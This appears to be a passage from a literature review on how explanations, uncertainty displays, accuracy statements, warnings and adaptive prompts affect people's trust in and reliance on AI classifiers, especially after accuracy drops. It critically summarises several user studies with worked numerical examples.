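A classifier's accuracy seems to affect trust more than its explanations do. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, Papenmeier and colleagues compared classifiers that differed in accuracy and in how faithfully their explanations reflected how they worked. Faithful explanations didn't make people trust a bad classifier, and nonsensical ones could reduce trust. People's behaviour didn't always match the trust they reported, which Dhuliawala and colleagues give as one reason for measuring trust with bets instead of ratings. Papenmeier and colleagues compared different classifiers, so they didn't test how people respond when one classifier gets worse.

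Explanations might still make people more willing to follow bad advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people decide whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered before and after seeing an AI's advice, which was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how the car's features had influenced the AI's prediction. Nobody learned whether the advice was right.

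People who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and gave it more responsibility for the outcome. People higher in either attitude were more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. Among people with similar levels of both, those who found the AI more transparent made slightly fewer of these mistakes. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage scrutiny and over-reliance at the same time. In their model, the increase in over-reliance outweighs the benefit.

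The experiment gives much weaker evidence that the explanations themselves caused over-reliance. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent people thought the AI was. People who generally like computers might rate transparency, trust and responsibility highly and also follow more advice. The direct correlation between receiving explanations and abandoning a right answer for wrong advice was only 0.105 (*p* of about .14 with 200 people). The correlation with trust was similar, at 0.097.

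On average, people abandoned about one right answer for wrong advice and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers, so their final accuracy fell by about three percentage points. They may still have accepted right and wrong advice at the same rate. If their first answers were right 62% of the time, they would have had more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct, which would account for the difference. The explanations apparently did little to help them tell right advice from wrong, since the correlation between receiving explanations and correcting a wrong answer was only 0.04.

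### A week with uncertain forecasts

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a field study of 51 gig drivers who work for services such as Uber and DoorDash, found that showing uncertainty can increase trust. The drivers used a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. One group saw a single estimate for each hour and for the week, and a second saw daily totals instead of a weekly one. Two other groups saw ranges from a bad outcome to a good one, and one of these also got more cautious wording, which described what an average driver would earn instead of what "you" would earn.

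Ranges increased drivers' trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by drawing attention to possible errors. More detailed estimates and cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when trust was low. This makes sense if drivers already know their earnings vary. A driver who expects $25 an hour and earns $18 may think the tool has failed, while one who saw a range of $15 to $35 may regard $18 as an ordinary bad hour. Trust averaged 3.7 out of 5 when drivers felt their earnings had at least matched the estimate, and 3.2 when they felt their earnings had fallen short.

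These benefits concern trust and willingness to use the tool, not the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The estimates came from historical averages, and the researchers didn't make them less accurate during the week. Drivers also had no set of right and wrong recommendations to sort. Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, and Chen and colleagues counted anyone who missed the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool. Some of the apparent difference in reliance may therefore reflect who stopped filling in surveys.

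## Does it help to warn users or tell them the accuracy?

A statement like "this classifier is right 90% of the time" describes all of the classifier's labels, not just one as a confidence score does, so it can help a person decide whether to follow the classifier at all. In the earlier example, the person who is right 70% of the time on her own should stop following the classifier when its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, but she may not if she still believes the old figure.

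### Stated accuracy

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave participants AI advisers of different quality and told only some participants how accurate their adviser was. The task came from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. Participants read five transcripts and guessed the honest contestant in each, then saw the AI's guesses and could change their own. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts (20%, 40% or 60%), depending on the group.

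When an AI adviser was right only 20% of the time, people who didn't know its accuracy followed it often enough to end up less accurate than they had been alone. People who knew relied on it less and avoided this loss. An adviser that was right 60% of the time improved people's guesses whether or not they knew its accuracy, and one that was right 40% of the time helped neither group. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people had expected the AI to be more accurate than the two weaker advisers were. Learning the accuracy of those two corrected a mistaken belief, while the 60% figure was close to what people already expected.

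Knowing the adviser's accuracy could have helped people even more. If an adviser picks the right one of three contestants 20% of the time, someone who rules out its choice and guesses between the other two will be right 40% of the time on average. That is better than guessing among all three, and better than people in this group did when they worked alone.

All the advice came from GPT-4, which had identified the honest contestant in 74 of 132 transcripts (56%). For the group whose adviser was right 20% of the time, the researchers chose transcripts that GPT-4 mostly got wrong. Telling this group that GPT-4 was right 56% of the time would have been very misleading about the five transcripts they saw, even though the figure was correct overall.

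An accuracy figure can mislead users after the classifier becomes less accurate. Developers usually calculate the figure by testing the classifier on held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training. If the pictures later become darker or come from a different hospital, the figure is still correct for that test, but it no longer describes the accuracy of the labels the user is getting.

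Users can notice that a classifier's accuracy differs from what they were told if they see how well it does. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that both stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust, and that the effect of stated accuracy could depend on observed accuracy. They measured trust by ratings and by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's.

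How long an outdated figure does harm depends on how much weight people give it. Suppose a person treats a stated accuracy of 90% as if she had already seen fifty labels, 45 of them right. The classifier is now right 60% of the time, and she gets feedback on every label. After *n* labels, her estimate of its accuracy is

(45 + 0.6*n*) / (50 + *n*).

This doesn't fall below her own 70% until she has seen 100 labels. If she gives the stated figure only as much weight as ten labels, it takes only 20. People might reasonably give more weight to a figure from a large test, but it would also mislead them for longer after a drop in accuracy. The size of the test doesn't affect whether the pictures have changed since.

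Updating the accuracy figure solves only part of the problem. If accuracy dropped from 90% to 60%, an average over the last 100 labels would still be about 81% thirty labels later. An average over the last 20 would reflect the drop sooner, but it would show 80% or less about 13% of the time even if the true accuracy stayed at 90%. Both averages require someone to find out quickly whether each label was right.

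*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an accuracy figure leaves out part of a system's quality. In each of ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting a fake hotel review, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score. The data-quality score represented how well the system would generalise to new cases, so a system with a good accuracy score could still be a poor choice.

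Without any scores, people delegated too little when few of the systems were poor and too much when many were. Seeing the accuracy scores helped people choose better systems but didn't change how often they delegated, and it helped less when most of the systems were poor. The group that saw both scores avoided the poor systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had always delegated. Even complete and correct information may therefore leave people relying too little on a good system.

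A second score like this could help after a drop in accuracy if it helped people see that a classifier's test result might not apply to their pictures. But Erlei and colleagues varied how many of the systems were poor, rather than how well one system performed over time.

### General warnings

A general warning doesn't go out of date in this way, because it makes no claim about current accuracy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants classified invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to whether they contained more dark or more light cells. They classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI, then 25 without it. The AI gave wrong advice on ten of the 60, all of which had the same close split between dark and light cells.

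The first experiment had 175 students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about its accuracy. In the second experiment, half of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated this comparison and added a group who read the warning but received no advice.

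The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong. For comparison, it also shows how often they misclassified samples that the AI got right and that had an equally close split in the other direction.

| Experiment | Message | Errors when advice was wrong | Errors on comparable samples when advice was right | Later errors on the first kind of sample, without advice |
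|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1 | None about accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but no advice at any point | 4% | 13% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that developers should emphasise the risk of error rather than accuracy. The averages support this, but the difference between the two wordings wasn't significant in any part of the session. They cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song that found no difference between the same two ways of presenting a 20% error rate. There is stronger evidence that some information about errors helps than that one wording works better than the other.

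The general warning worked much better in the second experiment than in the third. In the two experiments combined, it reduced errors on samples with wrong advice from about 32% to 24%. That is a useful improvement if it is real, but people without any advice made errors on only 4% of these samples. Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning at least stopped people repeating the AI's mistakes once they worked alone. Their evidence is that the group that never had advice did significantly better than the unwarned group but not significantly better than the warned group. However, the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

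Judging by people's errors, none of the messages seems to have made them reject correct advice more often. But the task was too easy to test this properly. People working without advice got 96% of one kind of close sample right and 87% of the other, so someone who ignored correct advice would usually still have answered correctly.

In a harder task, a warning could do more harm than good. Take the earlier example of a person who is right 70% of the time alone, and suppose a warning lowers her acceptance of both right and wrong advice by ten percentage points when she disagrees with the classifier. At 90% reliability, she loses 2.7 right answers per hundred trials and avoids 0.7 errors, a net loss of two right answers. At 60%, she loses 1.8 and avoids 2.8, a net gain of one. This may be why Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction did no good, since most of the advice in their study was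 right.

Knowing how often an AI is wrong doesn't necessarily protect people from its errors. After the first experiment, students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that 22% of the recommendations were wrong. This was closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates of 27% and 35%, but these students had made the most errors when the advice was wrong.

### Notices that accuracy has changed

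Telling people when accuracy drops would, in principle, make them cautious only when they need to be. Neither Hutchinson and colleagues nor Peters and Scharlau told people about the drop. Okamura and Yamada (2020) did show people the change in their experiment, described in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*.

Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and checked it for potholes. At each checkpoint, they chose between the drone's automatic inspection and looking at the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began, and the inspection's reliability fell to 50%. An indicator on the screen always showed the current reliability. The researchers had also told participants that people who checked the pictures themselves were right about 75% of the time, and that the drone's reliability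 could change with the weather.

For 28 people, the storm and the indicator were the only signs that accuracy had dropped. They inspected 15% of checkpoints by hand before the storm and 22% in the later part of it, which wasn't a significant increase. They kept using the automated inspection, even though it was right only half the time in that later part, while manual inspections were right almost 90% of the time.

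Okamura and Yamada suggest that people saw the indicator fall but hadn't learned what this meant for their choices. Their second experiment, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020), gives some support to this explanation. It had three runs of eight checkpoints, with reliability alternating between 88% and 50%. People who began in good weather again hardly reacted to the storm, inspecting 23% of checkpoints by hand before it and 28% during it. People who began in a storm inspected 46% by hand, then 32% when the weather improved, then 63% when the storm returned. The last increase was significant, so a reliability display may work better after people have experienced a bad period. However, the two groups had only 17 and 21 people.

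A message that interrupts the task to announce a drop in reliability might work better than an indicator that changes slowly or quietly, but it would be harder to produce in real use. In these experiments, the researchers controlled the drone's reliability and knew immediately when it fell. The operator of a real classifier would first have to detect the drop from checked labels or from a change in the pictures, such as poor light.

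Checking labels can reveal a drop in accuracy too late for a notice to help. Suppose the operator starts out believing that the odds are 20 to 1 against a drop from 90% to 60%. Suppose also that users are right 70% of the time alone, can't tell right advice from wrong, and stop following the classifier after a notice. They then gain ten right answers per hundred when the notice is true and lose twenty when it is false, so she should send it only if a drop is at least twice as likely as not. By the earlier calculation of how fast evidence builds up, reaching those odds takes about 12 checked labels on average. If she checks one label in ten, that takes about 120 pictures, by which time a bad block of thirty would be long over. She would also need to tell users when accuracy had recovered, or the first notice would become another outdated figure.

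A change in the pictures may be visible before a change in accuracy, but it doesn't show how much accuracy has changed. A notice triggered by dark or blurry pictures could also come when users are doing worse themselves.

### Prompts triggered by behaviour

A program can prompt only the people who fail to adjust, instead of notifying everyone. One reason to do this, given in the 2025 paper *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, is that continually monitoring information about a system can add to people's workload. Okamura and Yamada mainly aimed to test a prompt of this kind.

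They define over-trust as thinking that a system is better at a task than you are when it is actually worse. A program can't observe what people think, but if someone hands a task to the system, it is reasonable to infer that she thinks the system will do it better. The method then works as follows:

1. At each checkpoint, compare the system's current reliability with how often the person would be right by hand.
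2. If the system is worse and she chooses automatic inspection anyway, flag that choice.
3. If at least one of her previous two choices was also flagged, show a prompt.

A single choice never triggers a prompt, because the user might have made it by accident or to save time. In the first experiment, four groups saw or heard different prompts during the storm, immediately after choosing automatic inspection. The most effective prompt was the message "This choice might not be a good idea." People who saw it inspected 17% of checkpoints by hand in good weather and 63% in the later part of the storm. Those who got a red warning triangle, a falling tone or a cartoon drone inspected 37% to 42% by hand in the storm. Each group inspected significantly more by hand than it had earlier, but only the written message produced significantly more manual inspection than no prompt.

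During the storm, people were right 72% of the time with the written message and 60% without any prompt. We would expect about this difference if the message only made people inspect more by hand. Manual inspections were right 88% of the time and automatic ones 50%, so the proportion of each type in the two groups would predict accuracies of 74% and 58%. Accuracy didn't differ significantly overall between the five groups, although sensitivity (*d′*) was significantly higher with the message than without a prompt. The results exclude 78 of the 194 people who started, because they flew off course and didn't reach enough checkpoints in time.

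It isn't clear whether the message changed people's trust in the drone. It said they were probably making the wrong choice, and they may simply have obeyed. In the second experiment, people also got the message when they inspected by hand too often in good weather. Those who began in good weather inspected 19% by hand, then 50% in the storm and 22% afterwards. They evidently didn't stay suspicious of the drone, but they may again have just been obeying the message.

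The method requires knowing the system's current reliability and the person's own accuracy under the same conditions in advance. Okamura and Yamada set the system's reliability themselves and designed the pictures to control people's accuracy. They suggest that in practice, sensor models could provide the first figure and trial runs the second. But people's accuracy may fall along with the system's, as it did with Ingram and colleagues' blurred pictures, though not in the drone experiment. If a user is right only 40% of the time in the dark, a program that assumes 75% could prompt her to stop using a system that is more accurate than she is.

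The method would also need changing for someone who accepts or rejects individual labels. Drone users chose whether to use the system before they saw the result of the inspection, so using one that was 50% accurate was a poor choice every time. A person who accepts a label has already seen it, and it may be obviously right. Suppose a classifier is right 60% of the time, and a user accepts every correct label and rejects the rest. If the program flagged every acceptance while the classifier was less accurate than she is, it would prompt her on about 60% of the pictures, each time for a correct decision, and she would soon learn to ignore the prompts.

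### Prompts triggered by rated trust

*Adjust for Trust* describes a different method, in which the assistant responds to people's trust ratings. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant answered 30 questions, and after each one they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly, compared with 8% when they trusted it less. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

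The assistant therefore explained why its answer might be right when trust was below 5, and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both kinds of explanation reduced what the paper calls inappropriate reliance, which is the rate at which people accept wrong advice plus the rate at which they reject right advice. The largest reduction, 38%, came from giving supporting explanations when trust was low. Giving counter-explanations when trust was high reduced it by 19% to 36%. Giving supporting explanations every time was less helpful and made the doctors' final decisions less accurate.

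In another test, laypeople with high trust had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. The wait reduced over-reliance without giving them any new information. Showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was "thinking" when trust was low had no clear benefit. The explanations also helped in a test with a real language model, where the sum of the two error rates at moments of low or high trust fell from 83.5% to 68.2%.

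A weakness of these comparisons is that the groups may contain different kinds of people by the end, even though the researchers assigned them at random. If an explanation restores someone's trust, her later decisions no longer count as low-trust, while a similar person who received no explanations stays in the comparison.

It is also unclear how the method would work after a drop in accuracy, because it responds to how much the user trusts the classifier, not to whether that trust is justified. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and a user's trust falls from 8 to 4, she has probably reacted sensibly, but the assistant would start giving her reasons to believe the classifier. This might be harmless. In one version of the science task, supporting explanations improved decisions at moments of low trust even though the AI was right 64% of the time and people working alone were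 right 67% of the time. But those explanations came from a capable language model and may have taught people something about the question, which explanations from a failing image classifier might not do.

Someone who reacts too little would get no help. If her trust falls only from 8 to 7, perhaps because she hasn't noticed much of the decline, she sees neither kind of explanation. The paper suggests comparing people's trust with how trustworthy the AI actually is, which would fix both problems but require an up-to-date measure of accuracy.

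Assistants also won't usually have a trust rating after every decision. The researchers tried to estimate trust from what had happened so far in the session, including whether the AI had recently been right. Their best model's estimates correlated with people's ratings at only 0.51, and no method identified moments of high or low trust well. Most of the methods also needed to know immediately whether each answer was right. An operator who has that information could measure the drop in accuracy directly and tell users about it.
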